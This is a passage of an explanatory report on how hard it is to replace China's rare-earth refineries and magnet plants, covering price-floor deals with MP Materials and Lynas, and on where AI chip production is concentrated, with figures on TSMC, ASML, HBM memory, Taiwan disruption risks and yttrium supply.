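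The information in the licence files may be Beijing's most useful gain. To buy Chinese magnets, thousands of foreign manufacturers have to tell a Chinese ministry what they make, which magnets they need and who supplies them. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect. In 2010 the delays aimed at Japan also hit some shipments to the United States and Europe, but in 2026 officials could halve Japan's supply while exports to most other countries continued as usual.

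Beijing has less power over goods that have already left China. It can threaten to cut off a foreign company that resells them. The 2025 truce also left in place its ban on anyone passing Chinese dual-use items to the American military, according to the law firm GvW's *November 2025 Blog* (2025). But Chinese customs officers cannot inspect a motor shipped from Germany to Texas. China suspended its rule on foreign-made goods before it took effect, so nobody knows whether foreign companies would have filled in the declarations honestly.

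## How quickly can other countries replace China's refineries and magnet plants?

At the present pace, other countries will need well over a decade to replace China's refineries and magnet plants. China's share of the world's magnet rare-earth refining fell from more than 90% in earlier years to 84% in 2025, according to BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland. But companies outside China are building mines faster than refineries, and refineries faster than magnet plants.

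### The gap in 2035

The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to grow by 50% by 2035. With planned expansions, existing mines there would meet about half of that demand, refineries a quarter, and magnet plants well under a fifth. To close the gap, mining capacity would have to double, refining capacity quadruple, and magnet capacity grow sixfold, on top of the planned expansions.

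If companies build every project announced by early 2026, mines outside China could produce more than 50,000 tonnes a year by 2035 and refineries a little under 40,000. The plants that make metal, alloy and magnets could handle only about 18,000 tonnes. Rare earths make up about 30% of a magnet's weight, so that is enough for at most 60,000 tonnes of magnets, roughly what China exported in 2024. Much of the new ore and oxide would therefore still have to go to China to become magnets.

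In June 2026 the G7 countries agreed that by 2030 no single country outside the group should control more than 60% of the supply of rare earths and permanent magnets. If they meant world supply, they will almost certainly miss the target in refining. The IEA expects the world's use of magnet rare earths to grow by a third by 2030, to around 120,000 tonnes a year. Refineries outside China would need to supply 40% of that, or 48,000 tonnes, which is more than all the existing and announced ones could produce even in 2035. The target will be easier to meet if it covers only what the G7 countries buy.

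Meeting all demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, with nearly half going to refining and about a third to magnet making. The IEA calls the sum modest beside the $6.5 trillion of production at risk, but it is large for the industry, which would have to raise $6 billion a year, nearly as much as the world spends on rare earths annually.

### Why refineries and magnet plants lag behind mines

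Much of the equipment comes from China. Refineries need stainless steel cells for separation, metal plants need electrolysis cells, and magnet makers need strip casters and presses that align the powder. Few companies elsewhere make this equipment, so machines from outside China cost more and can take several years to arrive. The most extreme case is equipment for grain boundary diffusion, a process that reduces the dysprosium a magnet needs. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* lists only one supplier outside China, whose machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

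The estimated cost of Lynas's new Malaysian plant for heavy rare earths rose from about A$180 million in October 2025 to A$294 million in July 2026. Lynas Rare Earths' *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) attributes the increase partly to buying equipment outside China, and partly to customers' demands for purer products and general cost inflation. Across critical minerals, the IEA finds that a refinery outside the leading countries costs from 20% to more than 150% more to build and 50% more to run.

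Know-how is scarce too. The IEA lists gaps in knowledge of how to leach clays, in data on how each metal divides between oil and water (which engineers need to calculate the number of stages), and in practical experience of making magnets to a customer's specification. In December 2023 China banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets, having already banned the export of separation technology. The suspension of the October 2025 controls did not lift these older bans, so a company building a new plant cannot simply hire a Chinese engineering firm to design it and start it up. The bans probably hinder magnet making less than separation, because Japanese companies still know how to make the best magnets.

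Even experienced producers have trouble maintaining output. In the spring of 2026 Lynas replaced a movable crusher at its Australian mine with a fixed one, just as the ore was changing. More impurities got into the concentrate, and output fell at plants on two continents. Power problems had already cut Lynas's production of neodymium and praseodymium by about 30% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Lynas Rare Earths' *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 31 December 2025* (2026).

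Financing is the other obstacle. A developer has to spend most of the money before the plant earns anything, so banks want to see long-term sales contracts first. But customers want to see that the plant works before they sign, and carmakers can't approve a magnet before it has been made. Rare-earth prices add to the problem because they have been about twice as volatile as natural gas prices over the past decade, and most trading happens in China. Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* explains that without a reliable price elsewhere, companies struggle to write long-term contracts or insure themselves against a fall in prices.

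Mines have an easier time than refineries and magnet plants because they can sell concentrate to China. MP Materials earned more than 95% of its revenue that way until 2022.

### The MP Materials deal

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to give MP Materials a wide range of support. Kannan, Handler and Lange of the Colorado School of Mines describe the terms in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (2025).

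The central term is a price floor of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, guaranteed for ten years. Under this contract for difference, MP sells at the market price, and the government pays the shortfall when that price is below $110. The table shows the effect on 4,000 tonnes a year, about MP's present rate of production.

| Market price per kg | Customer pays | Government pays | MP receives | Government's yearly cost |
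|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $60 | $110 | $240 million |
| $100 | $100 | $10 | $110 | $40 million |
| $150 | $150 | nothing | $150 | nothing |

Customers never pay more than the market price, so MP can compete with Chinese sellers. The actual government payments are a little lower than in the table. For the last quarter of 2026, MP expects to sell about 1,000 tonnes at around $100 a kilogram and, given its mix of products, to receive roughly $8 a kilogram from the government, or about $8 million in total (Griffin 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). At the company's 2024 average price of $51 a kilogram, the same tonnage would have cost the government $59 million.

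The price floor also covers material that MP stockpiles or turns into its own magnets. Otherwise, the company would earn more by selling its oxide.

The government also invested $400 million in MP preferred shares that it can convert into ordinary ones, and received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. Together these would give it 15% of the company. MP does not have to repay this money, and the government gains if the business succeeds. MP's share price doubled within two weeks of the announcement. The government also receives the first $30 million of annual operating earnings above $140 million, and half of anything above $170 million. If those earnings reached $200 million in a year, it would receive $45 million.

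For magnets, the main tool is a purchase guarantee. MP is to build a new factory, 10X, that can make 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year, and the Department of Defense has promised to buy that much each year for ten years, for weapons or for resale to companies. The guarantee addresses the lenders' problem, and JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs immediately committed $1 billion in loans for the factory. MP is also expanding its existing Texas factory, Independence, to 3,000 tonnes a year. Together the two would make 10,000 tonnes a year, about 60% of what the United States used in 2020, counting magnets inside imported goods.

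### Japan, Lynas and the cost of other tools

Japan has supported Lynas for 15 years through Japan Australia Rare Earths (JARE), a company set up by a state agency and the trading house Sojitz. In March 2026, Lynas and JARE agreed to continue until 2038. According to Lynas Rare Earths' *Quarterly Report for the Period Ended 31 March 2026* (2026), JARE has committed to 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium a year at no less than $110 a kilogram. If the price passes $150, the two sides share the gain, up to $10 million a year.

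The commitment covers more than two-thirds of what Lynas made in the year to June 2026. JARE has also taken half of Lynas's heavy rare earths, and Lynas will offer Japan up to 75% of them. European buyers therefore cannot count on this supply, even though it comes from outside China.

The United States has been less patient with Lynas. It had set aside money for the company to build a heavy rare-earth refinery in Texas. Under a letter of intent signed in March 2026, about $96 million of it will instead buy oxides from Lynas's existing plants over four years, with the same $110 floor. The government will get material sooner but give up a refinery on American soil. If it spent the full $96 million on neodymium-praseodymium at the floor price, it would get about 870 tonnes.

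Grants cost governments less than price support for each point they add to a refinery's return. For a typical rare-earth refinery outside China, the IEA calculates that price support adds 2.4 percentage points to the annual return on investment and costs the government about $18 million a year. An upfront grant adds 1.3 points and costs $3.5 million a year. That works out to about $7.5 million a year per point for price support and $2.7 million for a grant.

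But those are averages, and plants usually close in the bad years. The Jervois cobalt mine in Idaho received Defense Department grants and still suspended operations when cobalt prices fell. A government that wants a refinery to stay open through a price slump, not just to get built, has reason to pay for the more expensive tool.

Buyers could pay the higher price of non-Chinese supply, which the IEA suggests treating as an insurance premium. It estimates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. But a single carmaker has little reason to pay this premium while its competitors buy Chinese magnets, so governments would probably have to require all carmakers to pay it.

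Countries can build stockpiles faster than any new plant. The IEA puts the net operating cost of a reserve holding a year's imports of oxides, metals, alloys and magnets at around $200 million, which presumably leaves out most of the money tied up in the material. If countries outside China account for about 40% of demand, the oxides alone would cost around $2.5 billion to buy at 2024 prices, though governments could recover much of this by selling them later.

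What a country should store depends on which factories it has. Japan can store oxide because it has the plants to turn it into magnets. A country with no metal or magnet plants would have to store finished magnets, each made for a particular motor. A year's reserve would have covered the disruption of 2025, when China's magnet exports fell short by about seven weeks' worth, but it would not last until a new refinery opened.

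### What was running in late 2026

| Plant | Progress | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia: neodymium-praseodymium | 7,260 tonnes in the year to June 2026 | At least 5,000 tonnes a year for Japan until 2038 |
| Lynas, Malaysia: dysprosium and terbium | 62 tonnes in the year to June 2026 | Gadolinium, yttrium and lutetium from the second half of 2027 |
| MP Materials, California: neodymium-praseodymium | 1,018 tonnes from July to September 2026 | Over 6,500 tonnes a year after expansion |
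| MP Materials, California: dysprosium and terbium | First circuits running | Commercial-scale production by the end of 2026 |
| MP Materials, Independence: magnets | First sales to General Motors due by the end of 2026 | 3,000 tonnes a year |
| MP Materials, 10X: magnets | On schedule | Start-up in late 2028, 7,000 tonnes a year |
| JS Link, Malaysia: magnets | Agreement with Lynas signed in July 2026 | 3,000 tonnes a year |
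| Iluka, Western Australia: refinery | 65% complete | Light and heavy rare earths |

Lynas and MP together made about 3,100 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide from July to September 2026. At that rate they would make about 12,400 tonnes a year, about an eighth of the world's use of magnet rare earths. Lynas's output will dip in the current quarter because the company planned to close its Malaysian plant for about a month of maintenance, according to *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (Claire, 2026).

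China's supply of heavy rare earths is harder to replace than its supply of light ones. Lynas made its first dysprosium in May 2025, which Argus Media (2025) describes as the first heavy rare-earth production outside China. Its output of dysprosium and terbium since then has been small and erratic, at 9, 26, 8 and 19 tonnes of oxide in successive quarters. The year's total of 62 tonnes contains about 54 tonnes of metal, enough for 5,400 tonnes of magnets with 1% heavy rare earths or 1,800 tonnes with 3%. Even 5,400 tonnes is less than a tenth of China's magnet exports in 2024, although many of those magnets contain no heavy rare earths.

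MP has a harder problem, because its ore contains very little dysprosium. Kannan and colleagues calculate that Mountain Pass could yield less than 20 tonnes a year even after expansion, whereas 10,000 tonnes of magnets need 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths. MP plans to make up the difference with recycled magnets and material from other producers. It also has a stockpile of several hundred tonnes of mixed feedstock, although it sold part of it this year for a use unrelated to magnets. But most dysprosium comes from clay mining, more than 99% of which takes place in China and Myanmar, and China's June export ban keeps MP from openly buying Chinese dysprosium as a stopgap.

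Metal making has progressed a little. Iluka, an Australian mining company, has produced its first commercial-scale dysprosium and terbium metal, as Claire (2026) reports in *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones*. Lynas is negotiating with LS Eco Energy, a Korean-owned company, over a metal plant in Vietnam.

Judging by these companies, a refinery seems to take roughly five or six years, even with a mine or government support. Malaysia approved the Lynas refinery in 2007, and it began producing light rare earths in 2013 and dysprosium twelve years later. MP restarted its mine in 2018 and was separating its own oxides by 2023. Iluka's refinery got its first government loan in 2022 and is still only two-thirds complete, although public loans of A$1.725 billion nearly match its construction budget.

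A magnet factory can be built faster. MP expects to start up 10X about three and a half years after signing its deal with the government. But customers then have to test the magnets and use up the ones they already have. As of mid-2025, MP expected Independence to begin production by the end of that year. Its first sales to General Motors were due a year later, and the company does not expect large volumes until the second half of 2027. MP will have needed ten years to build a full supply chain, from restarting the mine to starting up 10X.

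Replacement refineries and magnet plants take so long to build that a short Chinese restriction would end long before they were ready. Companies could shorten the wait by building every stage at once, which is roughly what the United States is now paying MP to do. They would still have to wait for scarce machines to be delivered.

### Would the new plants survive lower Chinese prices?

Sceptics can point to Molycorp, which went bankrupt when prices fell. MP Materials' costs in 2025 were an estimated $50 to $60 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, and its average selling price in 2024 was $51. On those figures, it made little or nothing on each sale.

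The $110 price floor is meant to prevent a repeat, and for MP it probably will. If prices fell back to $51 when MP was making 6,500 tonnes a year, the government would owe it about $380 million a year, which the Pentagon can afford. MP hopes to cut its costs to $40 a kilogram at full capacity, which it could cover at 2024 prices without help. But it has not reached that target, and the floor expires after ten years. Kannan and colleagues warn that if Chinese producers can still hold prices down then, Washington will have to decide whether to extend the floor.

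The price floor has not yet been tested by a slump. The Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium rose from $55.0 a kilogram in June 2025 to $100.8 in June 2026. Lynas Rare Earths' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the rise to strong demand and partly to the floor-price agreements. Lynas benefits from such agreements, so it may overrate their influence. But they could plausibly have raised the price, because MP stopped selling to Chinese customers as part of its deal (Reuters, *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers*, 2025), and Chinese refineries lost that material.

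Beijing could push oxide prices down again at little cost to itself, because most Chinese oxide goes to Chinese magnet makers, who would gain most of what the refineries lost. The magnet makers could then undercut plants in Europe or Korea that have no purchase guarantee. In *MP Materials announces transformational partnership with the US Department of Defense*, Adamas Intelligence expects that the United States may adjust its tariffs on China to keep cheaper supplies out. Those tariffs would protect the American market but not the European or Korean ones.

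Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm that BOFIT cites, worries instead that the plants will survive but never become competitive. Price floors and long contracts could create more capacity than buyers need, at a higher cost, keeping rare earths more expensive outside China even without a shortage. A government that wants insurance against shortages could tolerate that result, though it would be disappointing as industrial policy. Guaranteeing a price for one company also discourages competitors who lack a guarantee, although Lynas has since obtained the same $110 floor from Japan and the United States.

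Price protection is weakest for dysprosium and terbium, the metals that China controls. MP's floor covers only neodymium-praseodymium, and the company must repay its $150 million government loan for separating heavy rare earths whatever the price. JARE's purchases of heavy rare earths from Lynas have no published floor. MP and Lynas are building their separation circuits while China's export licences keep dysprosium and terbium about five times as expensive in Europe as in China. If Beijing granted licences freely for a couple of years, the price gap would shrink, and so would the income meant to pay for the new plants.

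## Where is the supply of AI chips concentrated?

The supply of AI chips is most concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC, a chipmaker there, fabricates about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips and packages most AI chips. But TSMC needs machines that only a Dutch company makes, and its chips need memory that comes mostly from South Korea. American companies design most of the chips and sell most of the design software. No country can yet make a leading AI chip alone, the way China can make a rare-earth magnet from ore.

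Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell chips that AI companies were buying in 2025, depends on all of these countries.

### Chip design and lithography

Newcomers can enter chip design faster than almost any other stage of AI chip production. In the mid-2010s, Google designed, tested and deployed its first AI chip in data centres within 15 months. Nvidia still leads, partly because many programmers already use its software. But more designers do not make the supply much safer, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all have their chips made at TSMC.

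Engineers use software to arrange the billions of transistors on a chip and check the circuits before manufacturing. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Germany's Siemens, which runs its chip-software business from Oregon, had about three-quarters of this market in 2024. A rival would have to write the programs and persuade factories to share confidential details of their processes, because the software has to predict how each factory's transistors will behave.

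A chip factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, printing each layer's pattern with light. Rubin's finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. It produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second.

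ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines, which gives it a larger share of its market than China has in magnets. It depends on Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors, and on the United States, where ASML's San Diego factory makes the light sources. ASML began work on EUV in the late 1990s, and chipmakers first used its machines for mass production around 2019. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technology.

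If ASML stopped deliveries, fabs could not expand, but their existing machines would keep running until they needed spare parts that only ASML could supply. Chipmakers also do not always need the newest model. TSMC plans to start using ASML's most precise machines, called High-NA, only in 2030, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call.

### The leading-edge fab

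TSMC makes Rubin's logic with its 3-nanometre process, a name for a generation of technology rather than a measurement of the transistor. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies to sell. It took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*, while Samsung had 6.4% and SMIC of China about 5%. These figures include cheap chips for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts TSMC's share of world capacity at 85 to 95% for processes of 5 nanometres and below.

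In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic, Epoch AI estimates. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers used most of the remaining logic, so if a fab had failed, AI companies could in principle have outbid phone makers for the capacity that was left. They probably have less room to do that now. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full in the third quarter of 2026, and 68% of the company's revenue came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips.

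Samsung and Intel are the alternatives to TSMC. Both released 2-nanometre chips in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung's foundry share has slipped since, and Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung must raise its yield, the proportion of chips that work, to win more advanced orders. Customers who switch also have to adapt their designs to the new foundry's process and make test chips. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that choosing a foundry and reaching mass production takes about five years. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but the slow start of rival foundries supports his point.

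### Memory, packaging and servers

An HBM stack consists of memory chips piled on a base chip that manages the flow of data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 83% of the HBM market, and Micron has the rest. Part of this supply also depends on Taiwan, because TSMC makes base chips for some of the stacks.

Having three memory suppliers has already helped Nvidia. According to SK Hynix, UBS predicted that the company would supply about 70% of the HBM4, the newest generation of the memory, for Nvidia's Rubin in 2026. SK Hynix then had trouble synchronising its interface, which delayed its mass production to the third quarter. Samsung finished testing first and began shipping in the second quarter, according to *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. TrendForce had noted in February that no single supplier could meet Rubin's needs. When one company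 is the only supplier, as ASML is, a technical problem like this delays every customer.

Advanced packaging joins the logic to the memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the logic chips and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of wiring, which then goes onto a larger base. Nearly all high-end AI chips use CoWoS. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's 2026 packaging capacity.

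Packaging has been a bottleneck for AI chips, but capacity has grown very quickly. TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. TrendForce (2026) reported in June that investors expected 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026, with another 50,000 to 60,000 at other packaging companies. Even so, Wei said in July that the shortage was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival technology from Intel.

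Finally, companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron put the finished chips into servers. All three are Taiwanese, and Foxconn says it makes about 40% of the world's AI servers. This is the easiest manufacturing stage to move. The companies have factories in several countries, including Mexico and the United States, and in April 2025 Nvidia expected new Foxconn and Wistron plants in Texas to reach mass production in 12 to 15 months.

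### How long would replacements take?

| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate time to add or replace capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | 1–2 years for a first chip, longer for its software |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Probably a decade for a newcomer |
| EUV machines | ASML | About two decades, judging by ASML's experience |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC | 2–3 years for a TSMC fab in Taiwan, 4–5 in Arizona |
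| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 2 years for an existing maker in South Korea, 5 in the United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 1–2 years to expand in Taiwan, up to 3 for a new site in Arizona |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | 12–15 months |

The times for logic, memory and packaging assume that an experienced company builds the plant. Wei estimates that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching mass production takes five to seven years, and TSMC starts with more experience than anyone else.

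Arizona is the best test of how quickly TSMC can move. The company announced the project in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a 4-nanometre process it already ran in Taiwan. It planned to start its second Arizona fab, for 3-nanometre chips, in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The date slipped to 2028, but TSMC then brought it forward because American customers wanted the chips sooner, and it now expects to start in the third quarter of 2027. The third fab should receive its first machines in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

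TSMC builds faster in Taiwan than abroad. It planned to break ground on a 1.4-nanometre fab in Taichung in November 2025 and start mass production in the second half of 2028, at a cost of about $49 billion, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground 1.4nm Taichung Fab on Nov. 5* (2025). In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, due to start production in the first half of 2028.

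TSMC's planned American investment has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, which will pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). At the groundbreaking for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026, President Trump put the total at $365 billion. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that Wei also announced the increase. However, The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reports that TSMC confirmed only the $265 billion. Neither figure has a published spending schedule.

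Japan and Europe will add less AI chip capacity. TSMC's first Japanese fab makes older kinds of chip, such as image sensors, but the second is due to make 3-nanometre chips in 2028. The plant it is building in Dresden, Germany, will serve carmakers and industry, so Europe will still depend on other regions for AI chips.

TSMC can easily afford these plants. It expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. The 2026 reduction would be about $3.5 billion on projected revenue of about $176 billion, leaving a margin of about 66%. MP Materials, by contrast, needed a government guarantee before it could expand. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about what the IEA estimates the whole rare-earth industry outside China needs over ten years.

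But TSMC's expansion will not make Taiwan dispensable soon. Of the roughly 19 advanced plants TSMC is building or planning for the next few years, 13 are in Taiwan. The company introduces its newest processes there first so that the factories can work closely with its researchers. It hopes to have CoWoS packaging in Arizona by 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until then, most AI chips that TSMC makes in Arizona will probably have to cross the Pacific for packaging.

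### Several governments with a veto

Four governments could each stop production of Rubin. The Netherlands could block exports of ASML's machines, Taiwan could stop TSMC, South Korea could hold back most of the HBM, and the United States could withhold the design software or the design itself. An order to TSMC would cut supply within weeks, while a Dutch ban might take a year or more to reduce output.

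Spreading the chain across four countries adds points of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each country had a 2% chance of a long stoppage in any year. If the causes were unrelated, the chance of at least one stoppage would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, compared with 2% for a chain contained in one country. Extra stages inside China add much less risk, because the most likely cause of a long stoppage, a decision in Beijing, would affect all the stages together.

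The same arrangement makes each veto harder to use. When China restricted magnet exports in 2025, its own carmakers could still buy magnets. If Taiwan stopped selling AI chips, it would lose its largest export business and risk losing ASML's spare parts and American software in retaliation. South Korea needs the same machines and software to make its memory. The United States has the broadest legal reach, because it claims authority over many foreign chips made with American technology, but a restriction that Taiwan or the Netherlands refused to enforce would have large gaps.

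A government has even less power over a stage where its companies are only some of the suppliers. If the US government stopped Micron from selling HBM to a country, that country could still buy from the two Korean makers, unless South Korea agreed to block those sales or the US found a way to force the Korean companies to comply.

China's position in magnets is therefore easier to use for political pressure, while AI chip production is more exposed to accidents and wars. Beijing can cut off foreign customers on its own, but an earthquake is unlikely to stop all of China's refineries and magnet plants. An accident or war in Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply of AI chips, even if no government chose to withhold it.

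### If Taiwan stopped

Earthquakes have caused little lasting damage so far. When a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southern Taiwan in January 2025, TSMC lost about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million), mostly in scrapped wafers. That is less than 1% of one quarter's revenue. The epicentre was in Chiayi County, where TSMC is building one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026). A stronger earthquake there could damage packaging plants, and packaging is the production stage with the least spare capacity.

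A blockade could stop Taiwan's fabs without damaging them, by cutting off fuel for its power plants. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and generates roughly half its electricity from natural gas, which is hard to store in large amounts. During the disruption in the Middle East in April 2026, TSMC reassured investors in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the government had secured enough gas until at least May, only about six weeks ahead. A fab needs constant power to keep its air clean and its machines stable, so even a partial shortage could ruin wafers.

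Estimates of the cost of a Taiwan stoppage range from about $500 billion to $10 trillion, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Event | Loss | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | $490 billion | Lost revenue of electronics makers |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | More than $2 trillion | Activity at risk, before sanctions or a military response |
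| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | About 5% of world output | Chips, trade and financial markets |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | About $10 trillion, 10% of world output | The same, with a larger shock to each |

Rhodium Group attributed up to $1.6 trillion of its total to companies that need Taiwanese chips. This is over three times the 2021 figure because Rhodium counted more industries. Like the IEA's $6.5 trillion for rare earths, Rhodium's total measures what depends on the supply, not how much income would fall. Bloomberg's figures estimate lost output, but they include other damage a war would do to the world economy, so they overstate the effect of losing the chips alone.

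All these estimates also predate most of the AI boom. TSMC's revenue has almost doubled since 2024. The 2021 study assumed that other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's foundries permanently. One fab in Arizona took four and a half years, even with TSMC's Taiwanese engineers available to help, so three years looks too optimistic.

AI companies would keep the chips they already had. If all new supply stopped for a year and no chips wore out, the world would end the year with about 30% of the capacity it would otherwise have had, assuming capacity would have kept growing at the 3.3-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates. That is an upper limit on the loss, since Samsung, Intel and the packaging companies outside Taiwan could still make some chips. Existing stocks would help only briefly. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026,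 valued at production cost, and about 700,000 of the chips it had in stock at the end of 2025 were older H200s probably meant for Chinese customers.

### The memory shortage

Memory has been scarce since mid-2025 because AI companies want so much of it, and the shortage of 2026 happened without a war, earthquake or export ban. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes the shortage worse because each bit takes up about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory. The HBM market doubled from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. By late 2026, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December.

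Buyers of cheap electronics have suffered most. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14%. It expects only about 180 million phones priced under $200 to ship in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. AI companies also pay more for memory, but a maker of $150 phones cannot outbid a company buying AI chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The wind industry has a similar problem with magnets, because new suppliers prioritize carmakers.

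Higher prices for ordinary memory are also leading manufacturers to move some capacity back to it. When SK Hynix had to delay its HBM4, it switched lines to the memory used in PCs and phones. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Vera Rubin HBM4 Expected To See Three-Way Battle* notes that rising prices for that memory have reduced the extra profit from HBM. If that extra profit disappears, memory makers will have less reason to favour AI customers.

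A shortage also tempts customers to order more than they need, as Japanese companies did with rare earths in 2010. Wei believes each customer tries to report its demand honestly, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because it is a chief executive's job to be aggressive. TSMC now sends its own staff to check whether American data centres are far enough along to use the chips. If memory makers misjudge demand, memory prices could collapse once their new factories open.

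Memory makers can afford to build new factories. Wei said in July that one memory company had a gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 68%. But the industry lost money in a glut as recently as 2023, and new factories take years. SK Hynix needed about two years for its latest plant in Cheongju, South Korea, while Micron broke ground in Idaho in 2022 and expected its first wafers there in 2027. IDC forecasts that shipments of phones and PCs will fall again in 2027.

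## Does AI hardware itself depend on Chinese minerals?

AI hardware depends on Chinese minerals, though mostly in small amounts. The most serious dependence is on yttrium, which chip factories use to protect the inside of their etching machines. Nearly all refined yttrium comes from China, so a long cut-off would probably reduce chip output within months. A shortage of magnets, gallium or germanium would mainly delay new factories and data centres, because the equipment already running contains what it needs.

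The last column of the table gives rough estimates.

| Material | Use in AI hardware | Amount needed | Known stocks | Substitutes | When a stoppage would cut chip output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | Coatings in etching chambers | Unpublished, but US use for all purposes is about 300 tonnes a year | Undisclosed | Few good ones | Within months |
| Magnets in chipmaking machines | Motors and vacuum pumps | Probably tens of tonnes a year for EUV machines | A couple of months' worth at ASML in 2025 | Grades without dysprosium, where parts stay cool | Not at existing fabs, but new ones would open late |
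| Cerium | Polishing compounds | Small | Surplus at mines outside China | Silica, for some steps | Not at all |
| Germanium | Transistors and optical parts | Milligrams per wafer | 5 tonnes that the US government could sell in 2025 | Few in transistors | Probably not at all |
| Gallium | Power supplies and lasers | US use for all purposes is 19 tonnes a year | About nine weeks' worth among US users | Silicon, in power supplies | Not at all for AI processors |
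| Magnets in data centres | Hard drives, fans and pumps | Roughly 10–20 grams per hard drive | Unpublished | Flash storage, weaker magnets | Not at all |

### Yttrium in etching chambers

An etching machine carves circuits into a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma also erodes the machine, and flakes from eroded parts can fall on the wafer and ruin chips. Toolmakers therefore coat some parts with yttrium oxide or a similar compound.

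In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium. In *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, 王 (2026) reports that by November 2026 a tonne of yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China. Dysprosium cost about 20 times as much outside China as inside, and terbium about 8 times.

Japan, which makes many of the world's chipmaking materials, has lost most of its yttrium supply. China sent it 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. Japanese companies bought more from South Korea, the United States and other countries, but their total imports still fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. Ramón Barua, who runs the rare-earth company Aclara, thinks most of the yttrium on sale outside China left the country before the controls. If so, buyers are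 running down a stock of unknown size.

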